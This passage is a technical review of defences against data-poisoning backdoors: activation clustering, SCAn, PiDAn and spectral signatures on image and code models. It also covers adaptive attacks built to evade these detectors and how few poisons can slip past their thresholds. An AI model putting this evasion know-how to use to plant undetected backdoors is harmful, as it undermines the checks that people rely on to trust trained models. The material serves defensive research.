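If the cluster contains trucks labelled "deer", a network that never learned the backdoor should classify most of them as trucks, so l/p is close to zero. If it contains real deer, the network should still classify most of them correctly because it learned from the deer in the other cluster.

A test that takes less compute compares the sizes of the clusters. If the defender believes that at most a fraction q of any class is poisoned, the test labels a cluster as poison when it holds less than q of its class. The defender therefore needs an upper bound on the poison rate for this test, though not for the clustering itself.

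The last test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. If a class's score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, Chen and colleagues suggest treating the class as poisoned and deleting the smaller cluster. Ideally, the defender would set the threshold from trusted clean data.

The table gives results for six of the ten classes, each tested with and without poison. Poisoned samples made up 30% of the warning signs, about 9% of the film reviews and 15% of the other classes.

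| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned | Smaller cluster, clean | Silhouette, poisoned | Silhouette, clean | l/p, poisoned | l/p, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 2 | 15% | 43% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% | 30% | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0 | 15.47 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 23.74 |
| Speed limit signs | 15% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 | 5.83 |
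| Negative film reviews | 9% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 315.5 |

Retraining separated poison from clean data most clearly. Across all ten classes, l/p was at most 0.13 for poison and at least 3.54 for clean data, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. Cluster size also separated them, but only if the defender set the limit at about 30%. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which tests a backdoor attack on malware detectors, reports that the released code for activation clustering uses 35%. That limit would flag the clean 4s and the clean merged digits.

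The silhouette score did worst. A threshold of 0.15 misses three of the ten poisoned classes, and one of 0.10 flags three clean classes. Even the best threshold in hindsight, about 0.12, misses two poisoned classes. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 both with and without poison, although 2-means had separated its poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly.

### A silhouette calculation

For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and b its average distance to the points in the other cluster. The point's silhouette is

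s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of the class is the average over all its points. A score near 1 means that the clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that many points lie about as close to one cluster as to the other.

Suppose three clean images lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and two poisons lie at 8 and 9.

| Point | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 0.82 |
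| 1 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 0.88 |

The average score is 0.84. If the last two points are instead clean images at 3 and 4, there is no gap, but 2-means still splits the row in two, for example between 1 and 2. The score is then 0.47, three times the highest threshold that Chen and colleagues suggest.

The thresholds make sense only for data with many dimensions, where most distances are similar and scores are low. If 2-means cuts a round Gaussian cloud in half, the score is about 0.06 in ten dimensions but about 0.3 in two. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports a test that kept only two dimensions, in which all ten scores fell between 0.307 and 0.343. A threshold of 0.15 would have flagged every class, and the scores were too similar to single out a poisoned one.

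### The thresholds on other data

The scores also depend on the network. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks of four designs on clean CIFAR-10 data and recorded the highest silhouette score for any class. The four scores were 0.52, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.24, so a threshold of 0.15 would have raised a false alarm for every design. They also trained six copies of the highest-scoring design, a wide network, on the same clean data, and the highest score ranged from 0.35 to about 0.5. A defender who trained only one copy could therefore set the threshold much too low.

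Xiang and colleagues then set activation clustering's threshold to the lowest value that produced no false alarms on clean data, which a defender without clean data could not have found. With the wide network, activation clustering still missed more than half of 18 attacks. Xiang and colleagues were promoting a competing defense, but this threshold favoured activation clustering.

The score was also hard to interpret in two other tests. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compared sets of clean images with sets that also contained images with a trigger. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets were among the highest. On network traffic, *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) reported a score of 0.62 for two clusters and 0.73 for three. The two-cluster score is well above Chen and colleagues' threshold, which would have flagged the class, but splitting it into two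 might not have isolated the poisons.

### When the cluster size gives the wrong rate

Natural subgroups, such as deer in snow, can make a clean class look poisoned. If 1,000 of 5,000 clean deer photographs show snow and form a separate cluster, the silhouette score may be high. The defender would then estimate a poison rate of 20% and delete all 1,000. Retraining without the cluster might prevent this mistake, but only if the network can recognize deer in snow after training without any. When one cluster of the clean 5s in MNIST was excluded, the retrained network recognized only 57% of its digits, although l/p was still 9.4.

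Chen and colleagues expected subgroups to cause little trouble because training requires a network to tell trucks from deer, but not one sort of deer from another. Their results with the merged digits support this. When they added poisoned 6s, 2-means separated more than 99.9% of those images correctly. Xiang and colleagues object that the method works only when the poisons lie far from the clean examples. Otherwise, 2-means splits the class along its natural variation and scatters the poisons across both clusters.

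This happened often in their own experiments. The table shows what the suspect cluster contained, calculated from their detection rates for three attacks. Each attack had 500 poisons and 5,000 clean images in the target class, so the true poison rate was always 9.1% of the class.

| Trigger | Network | Poisons in suspect cluster | Clean images in it | Rate implied by its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
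| Faint checkerboard | Wide | 442 | 0 | 8.0% |
| Faint checkerboard | Compact | 153 | 2,250 | 43.7% |
| Small cross | Wide | 416 | 1,455 | 34.0% |
| Small cross | Compact | 409 | 1,970 | 43.3% |
| Small square | Wide | 466 | 0 | 8.5% |
| Small square | Compact | 461 | 1,010 | 26.7% |

The estimate is close when the cluster contains only poisons, and three to five times too high when it doesn't. With the compact network, the suspect cluster held more than 20% of the clean images in 16 of the 18 attacks. The defender chooses the network's design but can't see which design gives the purer cluster. In a test on models that process computer code, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) found a smaller cluster in which only 0.3% of the examples were poisoned.

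A small number of poisons may not form a cluster at all, because 2-means looks for the split that most reduces the spread within clusters. Splitting off the poisons removes the variance ε(1 − ε)g² that the gap g between the two means adds to the class. Cutting a Gaussian class in half along its widest direction, where the standard deviation is σ, removes about 0.64σ². So 2-means tends to isolate the poisons only if

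g > 0.8σ / √(ε(1 − ε)).

In a class with 5,000 clean images, the gap must be about 2.8σ for 500 poisons, 5.2σ for 125 and 18σ for 10. In Tran and colleagues' example of planes labelled "bird", the gap is about 4σ, which is enough for 500 poisons but not for 125. Spectral signatures fail on small attacks for much the same reason.

The size test has the opposite problem with large attacks. When poison makes up half of a class, the two clusters are equal in size, as they would be in many clean classes. Above half, the smaller cluster is the clean one, and the defender would delete it. The test can fail well before that point. Chen and colleagues also separated MNIST classes with 33% poison almost perfectly, but the clean 4s have a 30% cluster, so any size threshold that flags the poison would flag them too. An attacker who knows about the 35% limit in the released code can exceed it by adding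 about 2,700 poisons to 5,000 clean images, though so many would be easier to notice.

Retraining doesn't depend on the poison rate in this way, but it needs a fairly pure cluster. If 500 poisons share a cluster with 600 real deer and the new network classifies them all correctly, l/p is 600/500, or 1.2, and the defender keeps the whole cluster. If enough poisons end up in the other cluster, the new network learns the backdoor and labels the excluded poisons "deer". The test also fails against attacks that put a trigger on real deer, since "deer" is the correct label for those images. Testing both clusters of every class takes two training runs per class, or 20 for CIFAR-10.

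Choosing the number of clusters from the data does not solve the problem either. Cluster impurity, an earlier defense by Xiang and colleagues, fits a mixture of Gaussians and chooses the number of clusters with a statistical criterion that penalizes complexity. It then blurs the images in each cluster and treats the cluster as poison if this changes many of the network's predictions, because blurring tends to destroy a faint trigger. It detected most of the attacks on the compact network but none of the 18 attacks on the wide network, whose representations have more dimensions and where it modeled each class as a single cluster.

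### The comparison with SPECTRE

When Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with earlier defenses in 2021, they left out the three tests. An oracle that knew which images were poisons picked the cluster with the larger share of them. The researchers then drew an image at random from that cluster, reran the clustering, and repeated this until they had chosen 1.5 times as many images to delete as there were poisons. The table shows the results for one-pixel attacks on the "deer" class, and how many poisons random deletion from the class would remove on average.

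| Poisons | Images deleted | Poisons deleted | Expected from random deletion | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 750 | 375 | 68 | 94.2% | 82.0% |
| 250 | 375 | 54 | 18 | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| 125 | 187 | 11 | 5 | 62.7% | 84.2% |
| 62 | 93 | 2 | 1 | 33.1% | 29.7% |

With 125 poisons, about 6% of the deleted images were poison, compared with 2.4% of the class. So the deleted cluster was mostly clean, even though the oracle had chosen the better of the two clusters. As with spectral signatures, the rise in attack success may be partly chance. Clustering did much better against large label-consistent attacks, which alter real deer images. It removed all 500 poisons in each of three versions of the attack, but at most 24 when there were only 125.

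Hayase and colleagues argue that the oracle should do at least as well as any practical way of choosing a cluster. This is reasonable and makes the poor results on small attacks more convincing. But they also replaced the method's own estimate of the poison rate with the true count. In the original method, the defender deletes the whole suspect cluster, which could remove more of the 125 poisons but also many more real deer. Removing a fixed number of images can even be a problem when the split is good. If 2-means had isolated exactly the 500 poisons every time, the sampling procedure would never have found the other 250 images it needed to reach 750.

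## SCAn and PiDAn: testing each class against the others

Activation clustering tests each class separately against a fixed threshold, and thresholds that suited one network raised false alarms on others. SCAn and PiDAn instead compare the classes in a data set. They measure how much better two groups describe a class than one does, and flag the class if the improvement is unusually large for that data set. Neither defense needs an assumed poison rate, and both can report that every class is clean. However, both need some clean data and work only if most classes are free of poison.

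### How SCAn scores a class

*Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces SCAn along with TaCT, an attack that defeats activation clustering. In TaCT, the attacker puts a trigger on images from one class and gives them the target label, then puts the same trigger on images from other classes but keeps their correct labels. The network can no longer rely on the trigger alone, so the poisons' representations look more like those of genuine images.

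Tang and colleagues tested both defenses on GTSRB, which has 39,209 photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. When they tuned activation clustering to catch 95% of poisoned classes, it flagged no clean classes under ordinary attacks but 77.5% of them under TaCT. SCAn, tuned the same way, flagged 0.15% of clean classes under TaCT.

SCAn assumes that the representation of an image in class t is

r = μ_t + e,

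where μ_t is the class mean and e is variation from causes such as lighting and pose. The variation has the same Gaussian distribution, with covariance S, in every clean class. The defender estimates S from clean images of all classes. SCAn then splits each class of the suspect data into two groups, essentially by running 2-means on representations whitened with S. The score of the class is

J_t = Σᵢ [(rᵢ − μ_t)ᵀS⁻¹(rᵢ − μ_t) − (rᵢ − m_i)ᵀS⁻¹(rᵢ − m_i)],

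where m_i is the mean of image i's group. It is a likelihood ratio on a logarithmic scale, and it grows as the two group means fit the images better than the single class mean does.

Even a clean class gets a positive score, because two means always fit better than one. The table gives approximate scores for four made-up classes that vary along one direction. Distances are in units of the standard deviation that S predicts.

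| Class | Score J |
|---|---|
| 5,000 clean images | 3,200 |
| The same images plus 125 poisons, 4 standard deviations away | 4,000 |
| The same images plus 500 poisons, 4 standard deviations away | 7,800 |
| 5,000 clean images that vary 1.5 times as much as S predicts | 7,200 |

The 500 poisons more than double the score. The 125 poisons raise it by only a quarter, which ordinary differences between classes could hide. With 125 poisons, the best split also divides the genuine images instead of isolating the poisons. The last row shows how a false alarm can arise if deer vary more than the other classes, because a clean deer class can then score almost as high as a class with 500 poisons.

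Tang and colleagues argue that shared variation is a reasonable assumption for faces and traffic signs. But in a collection of face photographs, they found higher scores for people who appeared both as babies and as adults, though these scores were still well below those of poisoned classes. The score is also a sum over images, so a clean class with twice as many images scores about twice as high.

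### Comparing the scores

SCAn measures how far each class's score lies from the median score:

J*_t = |J_t − median(J)| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median of |J_t − median(J)| over all classes. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the scores are Gaussian. The published formula first rescales J, but the rescaling cancels out. SCAn flags a class if J* exceeds e², or about 7.39.

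The ordinary mean and standard deviation would not work here, because a poisoned class inflates both. Among ten classes, no score can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. One extreme class barely changes the median and the MAD, but they fail when most classes are poisoned. The table gives made-up scores for ten classes, first with only class 10 poisoned and then with classes 5 to 10 poisoned.

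| Class | J, one poisoned | J*, one poisoned | J, six poisoned | J*, six poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 1.0 | 104 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 110 | 0.4 | 110 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 115 | 0.1 | 115 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 121 | 0.7 | 121 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.5 | 294 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 113 | 0.1 | 298 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 126 | 1.2 | 306 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 108 | 0.6 | 310 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 118 | 0.4 | 290 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 300 | 19.3 | 300 | 0.3 |

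In the first case, the median is 114 and the MAD is 6.5, so class 10 stands out. In the second, the median is 292, which is a typical score for a poisoned class. The MAD is 16, and SCAn flags three of the four clean classes and none of the poisoned ones. It would still flag all four poisoned classes if only 5, 6, 7 and 10 were poisoned, but it would flag nothing if class 8 were poisoned as well.

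In practice, SCAn can fail well before half the classes are poisoned. When Tang and colleagues gave it clean data equal to 1% of the GTSRB training set, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight triggers, each with its own target class. With clean data equal to 18% of the training set, it could handle poison in 21 of the 43 classes.

Tang and colleagues argue that poisoning more than half the classes would reveal the attack. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, such an attack lowered ordinary accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1% and attack success from 99.3% to 58.4%. But a defender who has never trained a model on clean data may not notice a five-point loss of accuracy.

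### How low the tested rates were

In the main tests of SCAn, attack images made up 2% of the training set, but they all carried one label, so they made up a much larger share of that class. On GTSRB, 2% meant 800 attack images, while an average class has about 910 genuine ones, so poison would make up almost half of such a class. On CIFAR-10, the attack added 1,000 poisons to 5,000 genuine images, so poison made up 17% of the resulting class. On ImageNet, 2% would be about 25,600 attack images in a class with 1,280 genuine ones. Either the poisons outnumbered the genuine images by about 20 to 1 or the percentage means something else there.

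These tests therefore provide little evidence about classes with a few percent of poison. A version of SCAn that checks images one at a time as they arrive provides some evidence on smaller numbers of poisoned images. Tang and colleagues estimate that it must receive about 50 attack images before it can reliably detect more.

SCAn seems to need little clean data. Tang and colleagues used 10% of each data set in their main tests, but 0.3% was enough to make the target class stand out. On GTSRB, that is about 118 images, fewer than three per sign. SCAn also tolerated up to 17% poison in the "clean" images of each class. But Tang and colleagues describe both results in terms of detecting the poisoned class, so the results don't show how many false alarms a poor estimate of S would cause.

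### PiDAn

PiDAn uses a different score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PiDAn*, start from the idea that genuine and poisoned representations lie close to different flat subspaces even when they overlap too much for clustering to separate them. For each class, PiDAn centers the representations using clean images, scales them to unit length and collects them as the columns of a matrix X. It takes the leading directions of variation, enough to cover 95% of the variance, as the columns of a matrix P. It then gives every image a weight by choosing the vector a that maximizes

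aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa, subject to aᵀa = 1.

The matrix I − PPᵀ removes the leading directions. If genuine images account for most of the class's variation, they also account for most of what is removed, so the largest weights tend to go to poisons. In a clean class, the weights should form a single bell curve, and in a poisoned class, they should form two. PiDAn fits one Gaussian and then a mixture of two to the weights, and computes J_t, twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Its anomaly index is

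Ĵ_t = |J_t − median(J)| / (1.1926 × APD),

where APD measures spread using the differences between pairs of classes. PiDAn flags a class if the index exceeds 3 and J_t is above the median. In the example with six poisoned classes, this second condition would prevent false alarms in the four clean classes, but PiDAn would still miss all six poisoned ones.

To find the poisons in a flagged class, PiDAn runs 2-means on the weights and deletes the smaller cluster. In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues used 20 ImageNet classes with 800 genuine images each and added 400 poisons to one class, making a third of that class poison. Against the hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues, the deleted cluster held 95.8% of the poisons and 4.4% of the genuine images. Using the cluster's share of the class as an estimate of the poison rate gives 35%, close to the true rate.

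PiDAn also needs clean images for centering. In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests against ordinary patch triggers, it detected 81% of poisoned classes when the defender had clean images equal to 1% of a class's genuine training images, 88% at 2% and 100% at 10%. These results suggest that additional clean images help above 1%, although Wang and colleagues report that performance hardly changes beyond that point.

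### Does a missed attack matter less?

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of poisons. When the poisons exceeded 10% of the number of genuine images in the class, the index was above 3 for every attack on both data sets. At 5%, the index was about 2, so PiDAn missed the poisoned class, even though the attacks still succeeded about 65% of the time on ImageNet and 80% on GTSRB.

Wang and colleagues reply that backdoors are considered dangerous because they usually succeed more than 95% of the time, and that an attacker needs more poisons to succeed that often. But their main tests cover three attacks on two data sets, and in four of these six cases the attack succeeded less than 95% of the time even at the higher poison rate. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 78.2% of the time on ImageNet and 84.1% on GTSRB, so if the attacks they tested are worth detecting, another that succeeds 80%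 of the time is too.

An attacker may also be able to try more than once. If attempts with different images are independent, at least one of two succeeds 88% of the time when the success rate is 65%, and 96% of the time when it is 80%. Using fewer poisons weakens the attack, but at 5% the backdoor is still useful.

Lowering the threshold to 2 might catch some of these attacks, but those with an index of about 2 could still fall below it. It would also cause many more false alarms.

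### Power and false alarms

The table shows how often PiDAn and SCAn flagged classes when Wang and colleagues tested them on the hidden-trigger attack. Each data set had one poisoned class, which left 19 clean classes in ImageNet and 42 in GTSRB. The expected number of false alarms is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the number of clean classes.

| Detector | ImageNet, poisoned classes caught | ImageNet, clean classes flagged | Expected false alarms | GTSRB, poisoned classes caught | GTSRB, clean classes flagged | Expected false alarms |
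|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiDAn, threshold 2 | 92% | 13.2% | 2.5 | 96.7% | 10.7% | 4.5 |
| PiDAn, threshold 2.5 | 92% | 8.9% | 1.7 | 96.7% | 7.9% | 3.3 |
| PiDAn, threshold 3 | 88% | 2.1% | 0.4 | 96.7% | 5.2% | 2.2 |
| SCAn | 83% | 6.8% | 1.3 | 96.7% | 5.9% | 2.5 |

Even at a threshold of 3, PiDAn would flag about three classes in a typical GTSRB run, two of them clean. Wang and colleagues associate this threshold with 99.9% confidence, which would mean one false alarm per 1,000 clean classes. Across their three attacks, the actual rate was 16 to 55 per 1,000, so the scores of clean classes evidently don't follow the distribution that the 99.9% figure assumes.

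With more classes, the median and the measure of spread become more stable, and an attacker must poison more classes to control them. But the number of false alarms also grows with the number of classes. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, 1,000 clean classes would produce 20 false alarms. To keep the total constant as classes are added, the defender would have to raise the threshold and would then miss more weak attacks.

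A false alarm can lead the defender to delete almost half of a class's genuine images, because the weights in a clean class have no natural gap and 2-means tends to split them near the middle. The GTSRB classes in these tests averaged about 820 images, so two false alarms could together remove about 820 images, or 2.3% of the data. Spectral signatures would remove about 5,300 if it deleted 15% of every class, but it would spread the loss evenly, while a false alarm could remove half of the network's examples of one sign. Before deleting anything, the defender could apply activation clustering's retraining test to the flagged classes, which takes fewer training runs than testing every class.

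SCAn can identify a poisoned class without correctly identifying the poisoned images in it. In Wang and colleagues' GTSRB tests, SCAn flagged almost every poisoned class, but the group it marked as poison held only about a third of the poisons and about half of the genuine images. Deleting that group would raise the poison rate of the class. Tang and colleagues reported much better results for the version that checks images one at a time, which caught 99% of TaCT images on GTSRB while flagging 1.1% of benign ones. Wang and colleagues were comparing SCAn with their own method, and the two teams used different attacks and set-ups, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from SCAn itself.

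### The attacker's choice of rate

An attacker who expects a detector can use fewer poisons, but the backdoor may then be easier to remove. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) describes this as a trade-off between detectability and robustness, where robustness is how well the attack still works after the defender tries to repair the network.

Their detector examines the trained network and doesn't need the training data. It searches for a pattern that acts as a trigger in the suspect network but not in a repaired copy. They measure detectability as the probability that the detector ranks a poisoned network above a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives results for a small visible patch.

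| Data set | Poisons | Attack success | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

Five poisons are 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 class. Hayase and colleagues needed 125 one-pixel poisons for a similar success rate, so a stronger trigger lets the attacker use a much lower poison rate. As a rough estimate for SCAn, the formula for when 2-means isolates the poisons gives a required gap of about 25 standard deviations with five poisons in a class of 5,000. At the other extreme, the 4,000 poisons in the ImageNet attack outnumber the genuine images in the target class by about three to one, so the smaller cluster would be the clean one.

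To repair a network, Lukas and Kerschbaum retrain it briefly on trusted images while pushing its representations away from the old ones. On CIFAR-10, repair lowered accuracy by about one percentage point after an attack with 10 poisons and by nearly two points after one with 2,000. With trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, they cut the success rate of every existing attack they tested on CIFAR-10 to below 5%, while losing at most two points of accuracy. On ImageNet, they needed 2.5%. A defender might therefore be able to remove a small attack they can't detect.

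However, once the attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded almost every time, adding more poisons hardly made it easier to detect, so an attacker could add them for robustness with little extra risk from this detector. Lukas and Kerschbaum also built an attack that splits the trigger into eight parts, shows one part in each poisoned image and uses several together at test time. It survived their repair, but their detector could still find it easily. They found no data poisoning attack that was both robust and hard to detect, but they didn't test SCAn or PiDAn, for which the trade-off between robustness and detectability could be different.

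### Attacks designed to prevent separation

An attacker can also keep the number of poisons fixed and change what the network learns from them. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that, like TaCT, include correctly labelled images with the trigger to discourage the network from relying on the trigger alone. They also use weak or partial triggers in training and a stronger one at test time, so that the attack still works.

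Each attack in the table put 150 poisons in one CIFAR-10 class, about 3% of that class. The figures are averages over three runs, and the shares of clean images are calculated over the whole training set.

| Attack | Success before filtering | Poisons removed by SCAn | Clean images removed by SCAn | Poisons removed by SPECTRE | Clean images removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.0% | – | 1.5% |
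| Patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 3.5% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Blended image | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.2% |
| Altered images with correct labels | 93.6% | 66.7% | 4.0% | 100% | 0.2% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 100% | 4.9% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Adaptive blended image | 76.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Adaptive patch | 97.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

SCAn deleted nothing from the clean data set, whereas SPECTRE always deletes images from its highest-scoring class. SCAn's deletions were less precise when poison was present. To remove 150 TaCT poisons, it also deleted about 2,400 clean images, roughly half the size of a whole class. Its average of 66.7% could mean that it caught every poison in two runs and missed the poisoned class in the third.

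SPECTRE did better here than in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, an earlier version of the same paper, where it removed no poisons in any of four attacks. The number of samples SPECTRE deleted matches a budget based on the correct number of poisons.

Both defenses failed against the adaptive attacks. These attacks needed a low poison rate, and they became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisons. But a low rate alone was not enough, as SPECTRE still removed 84% of the poisons from an ordinary blended-image attack that used only 50. The correctly labelled images also weakened the backdoor. As Qi and colleagues increased the number of these images from zero to 450, the success rate of the blended-image attack fell from 89.0% to 56.5%.

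The network also learns from these correctly labelled images, but a filter that cleans only the target class would not remove them because they are in other classes. The adaptive patch attack used about 300 of them in addition to its 150 poisons in the target class, so even a perfect count of the suspicious images in that class would miss about two thirds of the images the attacker planted.

Wang and colleagues also tested PiDAn against an attacker who controls the training process as well as the data. This attack, from *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019), trains the network to make poisoned and clean representations overlap. PiDAn's index stayed above 3 at every setting, and the network's ordinary accuracy fell sharply as the attacker pushed the representations closer together. But the attacker had poisoned 5% of the whole training set. With ten equal classes,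 that is one poisoned image for every two genuine images in the target class, far above the rate at which PiDAn began to miss ordinary attacks.

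## Removing a fixed share of the data in code and language models

SCAn and PiDAn compare the classes of a data set, and spectral signatures looks for outliers within each class. But the training data for text-generating models has no classes. A code summarizer, for example, takes a function and produces a sentence describing it, and nearly every training example has a different sentence. The defender therefore has to decide which examples to compare before deciding how many to delete.

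### Spectral signatures without classes

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi, 2020) treats the whole training set as one class, so the filter scores all the examples together. It still deletes 1.5 times the assumed poison rate, which is now a share of the whole training set. The triggers are dead code, which never runs and so doesn't change what a function does. A fixed trigger is the same snippet every time, and a grammatical trigger is generated at random from a set of rules.

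The single direction that Tran and colleagues used for images did not work well for code, so Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi score examples along the top k directions. Later studies usually set k to 10. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* also ranks the whole data set together. It introduces an adaptive trigger, which changes with the function it is added to and is harder to spot.

### Deleting 10% or 15% at every poison rate

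Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, argue that defenders are unlikely to know the poison rate, so they remove a fixed 10% or 15% of the data instead. They combine these two shares with seven values of k, from 1 to 50, and with representations from two pretrained code models, CodeBERT and CodeT5. They test these 28 settings against nine attacks, which pair fixed, grammatical and adaptive triggers with poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, for 252 combinations in all. Each attack trains a Python code summarization model to describe any function containing the trigger as "This function is load from the disk safely." Without a defense, all nine attacks succeeded every time.

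Removing a fixed share of the data still implies a poison rate. Under the 1.5 rule, removing 15% is the same as assuming that 10% is poisoned. If the ranking is perfect, this removes 14 clean examples for each poisoned one when the true rate is 1%, two for each poisoned one at 5%, and one for every two poisoned ones at 10%. If the true rate is 20%, a quarter of the poisoned examples remain. A clean data set loses 15% of its examples with no benefit, though Le and colleagues did not test one.

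The table compares the usual setting (k = 10 and the 1.5 rule) with the best of the 28 settings for each attack. BLEU measures how closely the model's summaries match the reference summaries, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model trained on clean data scored 17.50, and the last two columns give the change on the original test data.

| Trigger | Poison rate | Attack success, usual setting | Attack success, best setting | BLEU change, usual | BLEU change, best |
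|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1% | 0% | 0% | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3% | 28.1% | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100% | 42.1% | +0.09 | −0.98 |
| Grammatical | 1% | 0% | 0% | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100% | 4.3% | −0.03 | −1.03 |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100% | 99.0% | +0.12 | −0.44 |
| Adaptive | 1% | 0% | 0% | +0.73 | −0.16 |
| Adaptive | 5% | 0% | 0% | +0.04 | +0.04 |
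| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0% | 13.7% | +0.13 | 0.00 |

Le and colleagues conclude that the usual setting was suboptimal in six of the nine attacks, and that the best setting lowered attack success by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six. But the six include the adaptive attack at 1%, where both settings reduced success to zero, and the grammatical attack at 10%, where both failed almost completely. Almost all of the improvement comes from the other four attacks, where the average reduction is 62 points.

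Le and colleagues found the best settings by retraining the model after each filter and measuring the attack. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, so comparing the two shares across all settings is a fairer test of fixed removal. On average, attack success was about 24 percentage points lower when the filter deleted 15% of the data than when it deleted 10%.

The comparison with the usual setting is less clear. The 1.5 rule would delete 1.5% of the data at a poison rate of 1% and 7.5% at a rate of 5%, but the tests deleted only 10% or 15%. For three attacks at these poison rates, the usual and best settings have identical results in every column, which suggests that they were the same run. If so, the "usual" setting deleted more than the rule allows, and the table doesn't show how well the rule works at low poison rates.

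The reported attack success rates may also be lower than a defender would see after filtering only the training data. Le and colleagues also filter the test inputs, and they count an attack as failed if the filter flags the input. A success rate of 0% therefore doesn't prove that the retrained model has no backdoor.

Deleting too much data had little effect on BLEU scores. At a poison rate of 1%, at least nine in ten of the deleted examples were clean, yet BLEU changed by between −0.21 and +0.73 points. The largest loss in the table is 1.03 points, about 6% of the clean model's score. Some scores rose after the filter deleted a tenth or more of the data, so changes of half a point may be due to chance. An average over thousands of functions could also hide a loss on unusual code.

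### The poison rate also affects how to score

The best number of directions depended on the poison rate. At 1%, most settings with k of 15 or more reduced attack success to zero, while settings with k below 10 mostly left it at 100%. At 5%, three directions worked well, with average attack success rates of 39% using CodeT5 and 58% using CodeBERT. At 10%, two directions worked best, but the attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on average.

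This is probably because, as with images, rare poisons add little variance along the line between the clean and poisoned means. For the same gap between the means, poisons add nine times as much variance at 10% of the data as at 1%. At 10%, this line may be one of the two directions of greatest variation, and further directions capture only differences among clean functions. At 1%, a dozen kinds of natural variation may rank above it, so a filter with a small k would miss it.

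A defender who fixes the removal share therefore needs a rough idea of the poison rate to choose k. Choosing a representation raises a similar problem, because CodeBERT did better against fixed and grammatical triggers and CodeT5 against adaptive ones. Le and colleagues found no setting that worked against every attack, and they call for better ways to estimate the poison rate.

### Estimating the rate from a test score

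As a rough method, Le and colleagues suggest treating a large rise in BLEU score over the clean model's as a sign of a high poison rate and otherwise assuming a low one. When the test set contained poisons at the same rate as the training set, models with the grammatical backdoor had BLEU scores 3%, 23% and 46% above the clean model's at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

The rise occurs because the model reproduces the attacker's sentence exactly whenever it sees the trigger, and an exact match scores 100. If a share p of the test set is poisoned and the attack always works, the score should be roughly

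B = (1 − p)B₀ + 100p, which gives p = (B − B₀)/(100 − B₀),

where B₀ is the same model's score on clean test data. Le and colleagues don't use this formula, but it fits their results for the grammatical trigger closely.

| True poison rate | Score on clean test data | Score on poisoned test data | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.12 | 18.00 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 17.25 | 21.51 | 5.1% |
| 10% | 17.31 | 25.55 | 10.0% |

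A defender could observe the rise after randomly splitting data from an untrusted source into training and test sets, because both sets would have about the same poison rate. The defender would also need to know how a model should score on clean data of the same kind, and Le and colleagues suggest using published benchmark results for this. If the test set comes from a trusted source, there is no rise, and the backdoored models in these tests scored slightly below the clean one.

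Even with a published baseline, the method can't show that a data set is clean. The scores of backdoored models on clean test data varied by about half a point, as much as the rise at a poison rate of 1%. A rise could also have a harmless cause, such as functions that appear in both the training and test sets.

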